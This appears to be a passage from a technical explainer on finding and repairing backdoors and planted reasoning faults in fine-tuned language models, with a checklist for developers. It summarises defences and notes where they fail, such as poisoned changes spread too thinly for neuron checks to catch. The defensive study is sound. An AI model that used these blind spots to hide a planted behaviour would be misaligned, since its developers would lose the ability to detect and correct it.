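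Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot tampering that changes fewer than ten neurons. But fine-tuning usually spreads small changes over many weights, so an agent looking for a few strange neurons might find none.

### Repairing the model

*Thought-Transfer* reports the known attempts to repair a planted reasoning fault. More clean traces made no real difference, while preference training weakened the fault but did more damage to mathematical ability. Other repairs have reduced their target behaviour much further, but they addressed different faults.

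One approach is to add a small set of examples that reason about safety, such as the 1,000 in STAR-1. Yong and Bach needed only 50 such examples to restore most of a model's lost refusals. But these examples teach a model when to refuse, and a student's question about aromaticity gives it no reason to refuse, even if its explanation is wrong. The equivalent repair would be 50 sound reasoning traces about aromaticity. This would be easy to test, but it requires knowing where the fault is.

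SecurityLab's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026), a Russian news report from November, describes three ways to disable backdoors:

- *Cleaning an adapter.* The first method finds the directions through which the backdoor acts and removes them mathematically, without retraining. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.
- *Isolating the backdoor.* The second adds several processing blocks before fine-tuning and steers the malicious behaviour into one, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, attack success fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%.
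- *Finding shared components.* The third trains copies of a suspect model to respond to different triggers and looks for components that all the backdoors use. It suppresses these and then retrains the model briefly on ordinary tasks.

The third method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. BD-VAX, which *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares with its own repair, works similarly. Researchers tested the third method on backdoors that altered the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code. The news report mentions no test of any of the three methods on distorted reasoning.

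Cleaning an adapter can also remove behaviour the user wants. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) applied a similar method to a harmless adapter that taught a model to give short replies. Removing one direction reduced the size of one of the adapter's two matrices by 23%. Average reply length rose from 56 to 119 characters, compared with 141 for the original model, so the adapter lost about three quarters of its effect. The paper recommends testing a model's behaviour first and cleaning only suspicious adapters.

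*LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes treating a large shift in a model's internal direction associated with refusal as a warning sign. In a Llama model, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than one clean adapter did. One clean adapter is too few to establish what is normal, particularly since harmless reasoning data can also affect refusals. The check could also miss an error about chemistry, which might not shift the direction at all.

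*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another repair, which is to train a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model and then train it away. This may also remove the unknown backdoor if both rely on the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 115 experiments. Installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all of the rest. Across models with up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others.

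All these backdoor repairs depend on finding or disrupting the connection between a trigger and a behaviour. A false rule that the model applies whenever its subject comes up may have no separate connection to remove. The most dependable repair is therefore to discard the suspect fine-tuning and start again from trusted weights and data, which is simple but expensive. If the fault is in an adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but also removes everything useful the adapter added.

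### A practical order of checks

For a developer who has fine-tuned a model on public reasoning traces, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Compare the dataset with a trusted copy, if there is one, and keep the original weights. This finds alterations that look perfectly natural, and it is the only check here that gets no harder as the poisoned share shrinks.
2. Train a matched control on trusted data. This costs another training run, but several of the later checks need it for comparison.
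3. List the topics the product will cover and ask both models about each. For a fault that appears in 22% of answers on its topic, 12 questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.78¹²). Covering 200 topics takes 2,400 questions per model, far fewer than the 13,600 random ones calculated earlier for a fault that rare.
4. Have someone who knows the subject read a sample of the traces, including those with right answers. This can reveal a false rule before it produces a wrong answer.
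5. Use limited-parameter fine-tuning for the few behaviours that would do the most harm. This can find faults that depend on a condition nobody thought to include in the questions.
6. Compare both weights and activations with the original model, and check anything suspicious against the control. This can suggest faults that weren't on anyone's list, which the developer should then confirm by asking the model about them.
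7. If a fault turns up, retrain without the suspect data where possible, then repeat the questions that exposed it along with new ones on the same topic. The new questions help show whether the repair removed the fault or only changed the answers to the old ones.

Someone who can only chat with the model can run only the third and fourth checks, or just the third if the provider hides the reasoning. They could also ask an unrelated model the same questions and look into the disagreements, but many of those would be ordinary differences between models.
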